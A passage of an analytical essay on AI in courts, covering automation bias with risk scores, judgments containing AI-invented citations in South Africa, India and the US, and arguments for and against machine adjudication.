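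Local policy also matters. Detention fell sharply in New Jersey after the state adopted risk assessment but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, according to an opinion article in The Hill. New Jersey also rewrote its bail law and largely stopped using cash bail, so the tool alone does not explain the decline there.

### Do judges rely on the scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The first conclusion fairly summarizes the results of the Dane County trial and the effects on total incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia. It fits less well with Albright's marginal cases, where a recommendation changed many decisions.

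It also fits poorly with Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 review of 22 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as finding small reductions in incarceration. The pooled odds ratio was 0.63. If 40 percent of defendants were in jail before, that would lower the share to about 30 percent, which is not a small reduction. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and places that adopt a risk tool often make other changes at the same time. The better studies give good reason to expect a smaller effect.

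The evidence on over-reliance is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Judges often override the tools, so they don't follow them blindly, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined, although automation bias might have made it grow. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges would have done better to override less, which is close to the opposite of over-reliance.

A judge who often overrides a tool can still follow it in the wrong cases. In Dane County, the PSA recommended bail too often, and seeing it made the judge more likely to impose bail in the cases where it recommended bail. Some of that additional bail may have been needless. The judge also became less likely to impose bail where the PSA recommended against it, which may have offset this. The trial shows no sign of serious automation bias, but it doesn't rule out a mild form, because the error rates can't show which individual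 changes were mistakes.

Workload could change how judges respond to a risk score. Research on automation bias suggests that people rely more on automated advice when they are busy, but no trial has randomly varied how many cases a judge must decide in an hour. A judge with 30 seconds for each bail hearing may behave very differently from one who has time to read the police report.

### Would an LLM have more influence?

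The evidence from risk scores applies best to LLMs that also give judges a number or a one-word recommendation. It is a poor guide to LLMs that summarise the file, argue for a result or draft the decision, and there are good reasons to expect these to influence judges more.

The most important difference between a risk score and a draft ruling is the effort it takes to overrule them. A judge can overrule a risk score by saying "released". To overrule a ten-page draft, she has to write another, or at least request and check one. A tired judge who slightly prefers the other result may accept the draft to avoid an evening's work. The PSA trial didn't test this, because disagreeing with the PSA took the judge almost no time.

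A summary can also influence a judge before she has formed an opinion. In Dane County the judge had the police account and could compare it with the score. If an LLM summarizes that account for her and the same software makes the recommendation, her view depends partly on that software, so her agreement is a weaker check on the recommendation.

If a tool gives reasons for its score, they might help a judge resist bad advice. A bare score of 5 gives her little to check, but if the tool says that the defendant has missed three hearings, she can look at his record and may find only one. But Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. An LLM's fluent reasons could easily have that effect on a judge who doesn't look at the record.

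Judges may also view the two kinds of tool differently. Legislators imposed risk scores on judges who often disliked them, while the Pakistani judges who used JudgeGPT had volunteered. Some of them asked it how to decide a case. Distrust probably limited the influence of risk scores, but it may do much less to limit the influence of a tool that judges have chosen.

Courts could use closed cases to measure how a draft decision affects judges. One group of judges would receive a case file with a draft in favour of the claimant, a second group would receive the same file with an equally good draft in favour of the defendant, and a third would receive the file alone. Suppose 50 percent of the judges with no draft find for the claimant, compared with 65 percent of those given the draft for the claimant and 35 percent of those given the draft for the defendant. The draft would then have changed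 the result for about 15 judges in every 100, whichever side it favoured. Repeating the test with a strict time limit would show whether the effect grows when judges are busy.

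## What goes wrong when AI-written text enters a judgment?

Judges in India and the United States have issued rulings that cited cases an AI tool had made up, and a judge in South Africa probably did too. Invented cases are the easiest AI errors to catch. AI-written reasoning can also misstate the law while citing real cases, and the losing side can rarely prove that the judge used AI.

### A school dispute in Johannesburg

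The South African case began with a divorced couple's argument over school fees. In *FJL v TGO*, Judge Wright (2026) recounts that the father had agreed in 2019 to pay for private school for their two children. He stopped paying in March 2025, and in November he asked the High Court in Johannesburg to move the children to a cheaper school. He could afford the fees. They were 379,500 rand for 2026, while the business-class flights for one five-day trip to Europe had cost 623,237 rand.

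An acting judge (a practising lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge) ordered that the children stay where they were. The father then applied for leave to appeal, which in South Africa normally suspends an order until the appeal process ends. The mother asked the acting judge to enforce the order in the meantime. For this, she had to show that the circumstances were exceptional, that the children would suffer irreparable harm without enforcement, and that the father would not suffer irreparable harm with it. The acting judge ruled for her in March 2026. The father had an automatic right to an urgent appeal against enforcement, and three judges heard it on 12 May.

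Shortly before that hearing, the father's lawyers gave the court a list of errors in the March judgment. The lawyers counted 11, although the table in the appeal ruling has 12 entries:

- Eight give a wrong reference for a real case. For example, the reference for *Tyte Security Services v Western Cape Provincial Government* leads to an unrelated case called *Masako v Masako*.
- Three misquote a real case. Two of these quotations consist of passages from other judgments.
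- One case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, does not exist. The acting judge cited it in five paragraphs.

Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026) reports that the judge cited *Lubbe* to show that emotional and developmental harm to children is irreparable, which was one of the three things the mother had to prove. *Lubbe* was a lawsuit against a car maker, so it is an unlikely source of law on harm to children.

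The senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates and a court researcher confirmed the errors, and the mother's lawyers accepted the list. The March judgment had named the mother's junior barrister as the source of some of the references, so she might have been blamed for them if nobody had checked. Both sides agreed that she had not supplied them.

### Why the court made no finding about AI

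On 31 July 2026 all three judges dismissed the appeal. Wright, writing for himself and one colleague, held that the enforcement order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the errors. She called AI the most plausible explanation, "certainly for the fictitious Lubbe reference".

Her caution about the other errors is sensible, because a person could easily have made some of them. The acting judge twice cited the wrong one of two judgments called *Knoop v Gupta*, which appear in the same volume of the law reports at pages 88 and 135. Misreading a page number cannot explain a citation to a case that never existed.

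Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself. She thought it would be improper to ask him privately, where the parties could not hear his answer. Instead, she referred him to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers and to which he will have to answer, according to *Acting judge told to explain possible AI ‘hallucinations’ in judgment* (Broughton, 2026).

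She said that if she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute, and that the acting judge had broken his oath of office. *The right to a human judge*, an article by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, describes this as apparently the first statement by a South African judge that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional. The statement does not bind later courts, because the result of the case did not depend on it, but the firm expects it to carry weight.

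Opperman then decided the enforcement question again using real law, and reached the same result as the acting judge. The children had attended the school since they were about three and four. The school their father preferred would have taught them in Afrikaans, a language they had never had lessons in. The invented case did not change who won, but it still harmed the father, because a losing party relies on the judge's reasons to decide whether to appeal and what to argue.

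In another South African dispute, the false precedent supported a wrong result. A labour commissioner, who is not a judge, relied on a nonexistent judgment to let six former Post Office employees pursue unfair dismissal claims. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Labour Court declared the commissioner's ruling a nullity. The Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure for companies in financial trouble, and that procedure's legal protections barred the claims.

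### Should a fake precedent undo a ruling?

Indian judges have disagreed about this. In the Andhra Pradesh land dispute mentioned earlier, *Gummadi Usha Rani*, the trial judge relied on four invented precedents in a ruling on a report by an advocate commissioner, a lawyer whom a court appoints to gather evidence, for example by inspecting land. Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound* reports that the state's High Court let the ruling stand because the trial judge had applied settled legal principles. The parties could still challenge the commissioner's report at trial.

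The Supreme Court of India was more worried in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). Two judges explained that they were concerned with the process of adjudication, not the merits of the decision. SCC Online's *AI-generated fake precedents* reports that they said relying on fake judgments may amount to misconduct and refused to treat it as an ordinary error. They told the trial court not to act on the commissioner's report while they considered the matter. A month later, the Supreme Court called the circulation of such judgments a problem of epidemic proportions, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*.

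In July, the same two judges of the Supreme Court of India adopted a strict rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal in Mumbai had cited six precedents when it let a bank's case against a company go ahead. Three of the precedents did not exist, and the other three did not contain the paragraphs attributed to them. The bank said that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal listed all six in its own judgment and upheld the decision.

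The Supreme Court set both rulings aside. It held that a decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents did not affect the result.

This rule gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. It also means the losing side does not have to prove that a fake case influenced the judge, which would be very hard. But the parties suffer for the judge's mistake. The bank's lawyers had apparently cited nothing false, yet the bank had to start again 22 months after the tribunal's first order. In Johannesburg, the same rule would have cancelled the order that kept two children in their school in the middle of the school year, although neither parent had caused the errors.

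Opperman's approach seems better when the appeal judges can decide from the documents. They can ignore the false authorities, apply the real law and give the parties an answer immediately. The approach works less well when the result depends on witnesses whom only the first judge heard.

### From draft to signature

In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew opinions that contained made-up citations. *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI and that the judges had not caught the errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges, who then wrote to the director of the federal courts' administrative office.

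Most of these bad rulings probably came about in much the same way. A judge, or an assistant whose use of AI the judge doesn't know about, asks an AI tool for research or a draft. The answer includes case names, years and page numbers in the right format. The judge reads it to see whether the argument is persuasive, agrees with the result and signs, but nobody looks up the cases. In the Johannesburg case, the use of AI remains unproven, but nobody can have looked up *Lubbe* before the acting judge issued his ruling.

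The other side reads a lawyer's documents before the judge decides and has good reason to look for mistakes. Opperman pointed out that a judge's own authorities don't get this check. The parties may first see them in the ruling, and by then only the losing side has much reason to look them up. The father in Johannesburg had two barristers to do this, but someone without a lawyer might reasonably assume that a case exists because a judge cited it. Nobody knows how many rulings contain invented cases, since courts learn about them mainly when a losing party checks.

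Warnings do not reliably prevent the problem either. The Johannesburg court warns acting judges in its induction programme not to rely on AI for citations.

### Why errors that look like law get through

Before LLMs, a precise citation was good evidence that a case existed. A clerk might copy the wrong page number or misunderstand a judgment, but inventing a case took deliberate dishonesty. A busy judge could therefore check only the passages that looked doubtful. An LLM can describe an invented case as fluently as a real one, so the passages that most need checking may not look doubtful. Webber Wentzel similarly argues that these errors "present as law", so the judge's ordinary way of reviewing a text fails to catch them.

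Software could catch many false citations. A program that looked up every reference would have shown that *Lubbe* did not exist. If it also compared case names, it would have flagged that the reference for *Tyte* led to *Masako*. Comparing each quotation with its source, as the California default judgment assistant did with court files, would have exposed the passages from other judgments. The wrong *Knoop v Gupta* might still have passed these checks, because both cases have the same name.

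None of these checks would show whether a real, accurately quoted case supports the judge's conclusion. For example, a draft in the school dispute could have cited only real cases but left out the third requirement, that the father would not suffer irreparable harm. Every citation would pass, and a judge who already sympathised with the mother might not notice the gap. The omission would not have changed the outcome for this father, because he was rich enough to pay the fees, but a father who had to sell his home to pay them could lose a case he should have won.

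Calculations carry the same risk. Mawson (2026) reports in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that one South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile car payments. If a chatbot gets such a sum wrong, the parties won't find a false citation that reveals the error.

Wrong reasoning is also harder to prove than a false citation. A librarian could establish that *Lubbe* did not exist, but Wright and Opperman, both relying on real law, disagreed about what "exceptional" means. Wright held that circumstances can be exceptional because they matter so much to the children, even if such disputes are common. Opperman thought this conflicted with a higher court's view that exceptional circumstances are out of the ordinary. An AI draft could adopt either interpretation and seem reasonable, and a reader could not tell whether the judge had chosen that interpretation or had not noticed the other.

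As AI tools get better at citing real cases, invented ones should become rarer. Courts will then lose the clue that exposed the errors in Johannesburg and Mumbai, and any mistakes in the reasoning will be as hard to see as before.

### Why hidden use is so hard to prove

Even with a dozen confirmed errors, Opperman could say only that AI was the most plausible explanation. The best evidence would be the judge's drafts, notes and chat history. Webber Wentzel explains that South African law keeps judges' deliberations confidential and gives the parties no way to obtain such material. Courts also presume that judges honour their oath unless someone produces convincing evidence to the contrary, and most of that evidence would be confidential.

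This secrecy exists for good reasons, since a judge who had to publish every draft might be afraid to test an argument or change her mind. But it also protects a judge who pasted in a chatbot's reasoning without reading it. A duty to disclose AI use would help, though few judges have one.

Judges have always had human help with drafting, and courts have had to decide how much is acceptable. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an arbitrator's decision in 1999 while working as the arbitrator's assistant. The losing company learned of this from the arbitrator's itemised bill and challenged the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal sided with the arbitrator because the parties had agreed that he would have an assistant. The court said the question was whether he had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

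The same question is worth asking about AI drafts, but it is harder to answer. The arbitrator told Milo his views before the drafting began, and then made substantial changes. If an LLM writes first and the judge agrees afterwards, there may be no sign of what she would have decided alone. Judges also don't submit itemised bills, which might show how much of the work they did themselves.

Citations to invented cases can persuade a court that an adjudicator let AI make the decision. Milo cites reports that Quebec's Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's decision on this basis in 2026. Fake citations are strong evidence that someone failed to check them, but weaker evidence that AI decided the case, because an arbitrator might reach a decision himself and then ask a chatbot for precedents to support it.

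Even when a judge publicly admits using AI, it may be unclear which case he used it in. A US trial judge told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI in some of his work on a Texas election case. In February 2026, an appeals court reviewing his decision in a Texas election case said it was uncertain whether this was the case he had meant, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

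### A judge sued for using AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family court, tried to sue Judge Mari Parlade, alleging that the judge had relied "wholly" on AI to rule against him. His evidence was thin. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Parlade had rejected five of his motions together because they lacked the required words "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said he had included the words, but not in capital letters, and took the mistake as proof that a machine, not the judge, had read his papers. A hurried clerk could have made the same mistake, as could a simple text search, which is more likely than an LLM to be confused by capital letters.

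On 12 August 2026 a federal court dismissed the lawsuit without deciding whether Parlade had used AI. Judicial immunity stops people from suing judges personally over their rulings, even wrong or malicious ones. It does not cover non-judicial acts or cases where the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by AI could not be a judicial act. Berman (2026) reports in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that the court called issuing a ruling "clearly a normal judicial function". On this reasoning, immunity depends on the kind of act and not on how much thought the judge gave it, so Parlade would have been immune even if the allegation were true.

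The ruling decides only whether a litigant can sue the judge. It does not give judges permission to hand cases to AI, and a litigant who thinks a decision is wrong can still appeal. The ruling is therefore compatible with Opperman's view that a machine's decision would violate a party's rights.

Phillips's history also shows why immunity exists. According to the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was at least his tenth federal case about misconduct connected with the state courts, and he had won none of the others. Judges could hardly do their work if they had to defend themselves against every litigant who kept suing after losing. But immunity also makes hidden AI use harder to discover, because such a lawsuit normally ends before the plaintiff can demand documents or question the judge.

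### Is this just human carelessness?

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, calls the use of hallucinations as an argument against AI "entirely flawed" (*The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, 2026). He says a lawyer who puts false material under their own name deserves the blame, whether it came from the lawyer, a trainee, a judge's assistant or an LLM. His first rule is that nobody should use AI's work in a legal process until a human has checked it.

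He is right about responsibility, because Neals and Wingate would have been just as responsible for their opinions if an assistant had copied the wrong cases from a textbook. Looking up a citation also does not require a better AI model.

But deciding whom to blame does not make the mistakes less common. An LLM can produce a long draft in a minute or two, while reading the cases it cites may take a judge hours. Later in the same lecture, Vos acknowledges that AI will be able to help judges much faster than they can check its output. He expects that a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to review will end up approving them under pressure of time and money. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. If the court allows her only one month, the people who set that schedule share the blame for what she misses.

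## Why do judges say that adjudication must remain human?

Senior judges in several countries say that AI may help a court but must not decide its cases. Surya Kant, the Chief Justice of India, said in June 2026 that AI cannot determine outcomes, assess witnesses' credibility, evaluate evidence or exercise discretion, according to The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026). D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice, wants judges to keep deciding cases and explaining their reasons themselves, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, told ABC News that if judging passed to machines, "a very important part of our democratic fabric would be lost".

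Some of the judges' reasons concern faults in today's AI tools, such as inventing cases, and would weaken if the tools improved. Other reasons would apply even if the tools never made a mistake. Neilson reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (2026) that Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, fears AI will one day reach fairer and more predictable outcomes than judges do. If that happens, objections based only on AI's mistakes will no longer apply.

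### Could better software answer the objections?

The argument from accuracy is that LLMs are unfit to decide cases because they make things up, and a court must get the facts and the law right. In *Remarks on the launch*, a speech about a new handbook on AI and law, Bell (2025) cites a study in which LLMs hallucinated on 69 to 88 percent of specific legal questions. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, which were already out of date when he spoke. Newer models do much better, at least on clear questions like the car accident case, where GPT-5 gave the expected answer every time.

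A similar argument is that courts owe everyone equal treatment and AI can produce biased results, so a person must have the last word. Surya Kant made this point in 2025, according to Greater Kashmir's *AI can assist, but not replace human judgment in justice* (2025). *JustEva* (2025), a toolkit for testing LLMs on legal tasks, found significant unfairness in current models. But human judges are biased too, and a model's bias is easier to measure. A court can give a model the same case 1,000 times and change only the defendant's name. This test finds bias only in the details someone thought to change, but courts can't test judges in a comparable way, because a judge would soon notice the repeated case.

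Justice Vikram Nath of India's Supreme Court argues that a machine that learns from data cannot decide bail, matrimonial and constitutional cases, because they depend on particular facts that no fixed dataset covers. LatestLaws' *AI can assist, but never replace Judicial Mind in Judgment Writing* (2026) reports his example of telling apart co-accused in the same FIR, the police report that opens a criminal case in India. Suppose an FIR names two brothers after a street fight. One swung an iron rod, and the other arrived later and called an ambulance. A risk score based on age and record might treat them alike, but an LLM that read the witness statements would probably tell them apart. Nath's argument is therefore stronger against scoring formulas than against LLMs. A judge may still notice something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down, unless she decides the case from written submissions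 alone.

Opacity is a harder problem, because the losing side should be able to find out why it lost, and even a model's designers cannot fully trace how it reached an answer. Its rulings therefore lack a basic requirement of justice. Kyrou (2026), head of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, reports that Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, asked whether resolving a dispute with AI is any different from throwing dice. It is different because a dice throw does not depend on the evidence, whereas someone can test whether a model's answer does by removing one fact from the file and running the model again. Human reasoning can also be hidden, as in the war crimes experiment, where sympathy seems to have influenced the judges but none of them mentioned it. An LLM's written reasons may likewise not be what produced its answer, so more fluent explanations would not solve the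 problem.

Justice Dipankar Datta has twice dictated an order in open court and then refused to sign it after looking at the file again and realising that the order needed correcting. He suggested that AI would struggle to correct itself in this way, according to LiveLaw's *AI May Assist, But Only More Judges Can Match Exploding Supreme Court* (2026). This is a weak claim about software, because a court could easily make a model re-examine every file before a ruling takes effect. Vos lists Bell's complaints about chatbots, including the nearly opposite one that they change a confident answer too calmly when someone challenges it.

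The story better supports leaving time between the decision and the signature. Datta also knew the case well enough to doubt his own order. A judge who signs a draft written by someone else, or by an LLM, is less likely to doubt it.

### Would a perfect machine still be the wrong judge?

Kyrou's main argument is that a judge who shares a decision with software breaks the oath of office, because judges swear to do right to everyone according to law and only the person who swore can keep that promise. Opperman's statement in the Johannesburg school case relies on the same idea. In a speech published by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026), Chief Justice Niall of Victoria says that public trust in courts depends on accountability, which requires a conscious human choice.

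Judges are less accountable than this suggests. Litigants generally cannot sue them over a wrong ruling, as Phillips found in Nevada, and the usual remedy is an appeal, which could also correct a machine's ruling. A named official could take responsibility for the machine too, but would answer for the system as a whole, much as a minister does, and could not tell a tenant why she lost her home. The oath matters most when a ruling will anger somebody powerful, because the judge may suffer for keeping it. Threats would not affect a machine's rulings, but whoever controls its settings could change them.

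Another argument comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who wrote that adjudication is distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, their participation is meaningless and the machine is not adjudicating. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) sets out this argument and a related one by Jeremy Waldron, that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having a view of their own.

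Whether an LLM responds to reasons depends on what "respond" means. GPT-4o upheld the war crimes conviction less often when precedent weighed against it, so legal arguments do change its answers. But if responding requires understanding, better answers can't prove that an LLM does it. Similarly, the right words don't prove respect. Most people would think less of a condolence letter, however well worded, once they learned that a mail-merge program had produced it.

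Courts often fail to show this respect. Defendants in Cook County had about 30 seconds with a judge they could see only on a monitor. People might feel more heard, even with no human listening, if a machine let them explain themselves for an hour.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that AI should never replace a judge because judging requires a moral and emotional response to people and their failings, which AI lacks. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* quotes him as saying that "the work of a judge can never be impersonal". Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, likewise says that AI cannot replicate the conscience and compassion that justice needs, according to The Star's *CJ* (2026).

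The usual case for leaving mercy to humans is that a judge can be moved by a defendant's circumstances, such as those of a man who stole to pay for his daughter's medicine, and give a lighter sentence. But emotional responses can also count against defendants, as they apparently did against the one who ridiculed the war crimes tribunal. A model could recommend leniency for every parent in the same position, including those who are bad at showing remorse. Although it could not be moved by them, most defendants would probably care more about the length of their sentence.

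Quinlan's objection does not depend on the outcome. He asked Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to rewrite a poem about mortality in the style of the singer Nick Cave, and the result referred to the death of Cave's son. Quinlan said this would have bordered on offensive if Claude were not a computer program, because it used a personal tragedy without any sense of what tragedy feels like. He fears that law made without human experience will become unrecognisable and inhumane. It is hard to see what evidence could refute this fear, and hard to explain to someone in jail awaiting trial why the feeling behind a ruling should matter more than getting one.

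Vos gives the worry a more practical form in an April 2026 speech, arguing that legal principles have to change as society does and that machines will probably not be able to develop them for humanity's benefit as human judges can (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). The Kansas damages cap, which many judges in the car accident experiment avoided before the state's supreme court struck it down, is a good example. Courts could try to keep cases that change the law for humans and give routine ones to machines, but cases that change the law often look routine when they arrive, so somebody would still need to read the routine ones with an open mind.

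The strongest argument for keeping adjudication human is judicial independence, at least in cases against the government or large companies. A court must be independent of anyone with an interest in its rulings. Bell points out that private companies build the models, resist sharing information about their algorithms, and can influence which data goes into the models. So a court that lets a model decide gives those companies some power over its rulings.

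A court could depend less on vendors by running its own model, but the state that pays for and maintains the model is also a party to many of the cases. A government that wants to influence 1,000 judges has to pressure them one by one, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist, whereas it may be able to influence a single model by changing one paragraph of hidden instructions. Making the model more accurate would not reduce this risk, but publishing the instructions and letting outsiders test each update would.

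### Do people see machine judges as unfair?

Sumption also argues that people will be less willing to accept losing if the decision seems to come from a machine. Courts need this acceptance. In *The State of the Australian Judicature in 2025*, Gageler (2025), the Chief Justice of Australia, warns that a court system cannot function without public confidence. Researchers can test this argument because it includes a prediction about what people think.

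Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in September 2020 with 1,710 people, chosen to resemble the US population. Each read one story in which a man called John Smith was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

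The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing raised the score by 0.30 points, and decisions that people could understand also scored higher. If a hearing raises a machine's score about as much as a human's, a machine that holds a hearing would score about 0.17 points below a human who doesn't. Making the machine's decision easier to understand could close the rest of the gap.

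The reasons for the gap don't fit Sumption's account very well. The gap had more to do with whether people thought the decision-maker was accurate and thorough than with whether they thought it understood John or gave him a voice. If that is right, better software could mostly overcome people's objection. But the analysis was exploratory, and participants judged a stranger's case two years before ChatGPT came out. Someone who has just lost custody of a child may care much more about who decided.

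Adding human review can close the gap in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decisions. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 participants rate decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. In a talk on the experiments, Hermstrüwer (2026) explains that some of the stories described a thorough review and others a brief one. Even a minimal review closed the gap on average. It closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A smaller experiment with 264 people, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), also found that people saw mixed human–AI decisions much as they saw human ones.

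Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal check by a person can make a bad algorithm look legitimate. Their result weakens the argument that courts need careful human judging to keep public acceptance. A court could keep most people's confidence by having a judge glance at each recommendation, so public opinion is unlikely to force it to do more.

Opinion polls are less favourable to AI. Niall cites a 2025 US poll by the National Center for State Courts in which 51 percent agreed that AI would hurt state courts by increasing the risk of mistakes and making decisions harder to trust, while 31 percent thought it would make courts more efficient. That poll was about AI in courts generally, so people who worry about mistakes in a transcript would agree with the first statement even if they had no view on machine judges.

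### Vos's position

In his Sydney lecture of August 2026, Vos argued that judges must embrace AI but that machines must not decide cases without the parties' consent. He thinks judges who resist AI will damage public confidence, because almost every litigant already asks a chatbot about their legal problem before seeing a lawyer. LLMs save hours of drudgery on summaries, chronologies and basic research, and he finds the quality of their work "generally remarkable". He warns that courts may become irrelevant if they ignore how people now live, and he considers such irrelevance the greatest threat to the rule of law.

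Vos objects to imposing machine decisions because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal", and he believes an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree. He also says the right to a human decision is so deeply rooted in the constitution that only legislation could change it. In most countries, nobody has yet built a suitable model or tested it for reliability and bias.

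Vos nevertheless expects machines to decide some cases. He thinks they may begin with calculations, such as damages for an injury or the value of shares in a company, and that people will come to accept machine decisions in small disputes because the machines are cheap. He asks whether everyone should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

It can be hard to draw the line between a decision that a machine assists and one that it makes, because the same tool can look up the law for a judge and tell her who should win. News Arena India's *AI shouldn't be used to decide even 'simple' court cases* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, describes two systems on either side of that line. In Frankfurt, a court tested software called Frauke on air passengers' claims. The judge rules, then assembles the judgment from passages that Frauke has prepared. In a Taiwanese pilot for drink-driving and some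 fraud cases, the software drafts everything, including the verdict, and the judge can issue the draft unchanged. Both systems involve a judge, but only the Frankfurt system requires the judge to reach a decision before reading the draft.

Vos's example of a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations shows how a shortage of time alone can move a court from human to machine adjudication. If she has one 40-hour week to review them, she can spend 2 minutes and 24 seconds on each case. If the files average 55 pages, like the California debt cases, and she reads a page a minute, she can read just over two pages of each. Even with four weeks, she has less than ten minutes per case. Reading everything would take about 23 weeks.

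She could instead read about 43 files properly in a week and approve the rest unread. If the machine is wrong in 30 of the 1,000 cases and she picks files at random, she can expect to find one or two of the mistakes. The people whose files she didn't read would get a machine's decision with a judge's signature. She would do better to review only the cases where the losing side objects. If 100 people object, she can spend 24 minutes on each case, though people who don't understand the ruling may never object.

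Vos's consent rule protects people from decisions made by machines but not from those a judge makes with a machine's help, so a court can avoid asking for consent by giving a judge two minutes to approve each recommendation. Few people would complain, since they seem to find even a brief review fair. The rule would work better if it also applied when the judge lacks time to read the file.

### Who can consent to a machine judge?

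Vos notes that people already accept some machine decisions. eBay resolves about 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, 90 percent of them without human intervention. This is good evidence that people will use such a system when the stakes are low, but weaker evidence of informed consent, because few buyers think about disputes when they accept a website's terms. John Smith, the camera buyer in Chen and colleagues' experiment, had "agreed" to arbitration in much the same way.

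Arbitration between businesses is a better test of whether adjudication must remain human. In December 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be resolved from documents alone. Vos was unsure whether the limit on the amount in dispute was $25,000 or $50,000. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes final. Vos sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties agreeing to this. A builder and a supplier arguing over a $20,000 delivery know about the choice in advance and can weigh a quick, cheap decision against a higher risk of error.

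The loser may still challenge the result. Under the New York Convention, an international treaty on arbitration, a court can refuse to enforce a foreign award that conflicts with public policy, and Vos expects some losers to make that argument against machine-made awards. Most disputes this small are probably domestic, but national laws allow similar challenges. If the winner of $20,000 has to spend $15,000 defending the award in court, the procedure is no longer cheap. A human reviewer makes such a challenge harder, so the association has a practical reason to keep the reviewer even if the reviews rarely change anything.

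Consent to a machine's decision is more doubtful when the alternative is a long wait. Vos imagines litigants choosing between a free machine decision in minutes and a human judge in months or years. A worker who needs her unpaid wages this month has little choice. Removing the machine wouldn't get her a judge any sooner, so the better remedy is to offer both and shorten the wait for a judge.

Requiring both sides to consent also lets a party who benefits from delay block a machine decision. If the employer owes the wages, he can put off paying them by insisting on his right to a human judge. Machine decisions by consent would therefore do least for people whose opponents are stalling. A legislature could let the claimant choose a machine decision without the employer's consent and give the employer a prompt appeal to a judge, but this would break Vos's rule that both sides must consent.

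### The case for machine judges

Some scholars think critics hold machines to a standard that human judges don't meet. The American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that the question about AI judges is "only whether they are at least as fair as human judges". Aziz Huq, another American law professor, writes that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". Chen and colleagues, who quote both, also cite the English barrister David Pannick, who has wondered whether a computer program could make sentences more consistent and save money on appeals. Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding some low-stakes disputes.

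An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that people who end up in court don't want judges and only want their problems solved. It cites a Gallup poll in which Americans' confidence in the courts fell to a record low of 35 percent. The poll is a reason not to assume that people revere human judges, but it does not show that they would trust a machine more.

Delay is the best argument for letting machines decide cases. Suppose a trader in India is rightly owed 100,000 rupees. A judge would decide correctly 95 percent of the time but take ten years, while a machine would decide today and be correct 85 percent of the time. If money earns 6 percent a year and the court adds no interest, 100,000 rupees in ten years is worth about 56,000 now. On average, the trader would therefore get about 53,000 rupees in today's money from the judge and 85,000 from the machine. He would be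 better off with the machine even though it makes three times as many mistakes.

The calculation leaves out defendants who owe nothing. A machine that wrongly orders one of them to pay harms that person immediately, and an innocent defendant in a civil case may prefer to wait. The calculation also assumes that the only alternative to a fast machine is a slow judge. India has thousands of judicial vacancies, and filling them would shorten the wait while humans still decided the cases. But governments have left such vacancies open for years, so insisting on a human judge would not by itself get the trader one.

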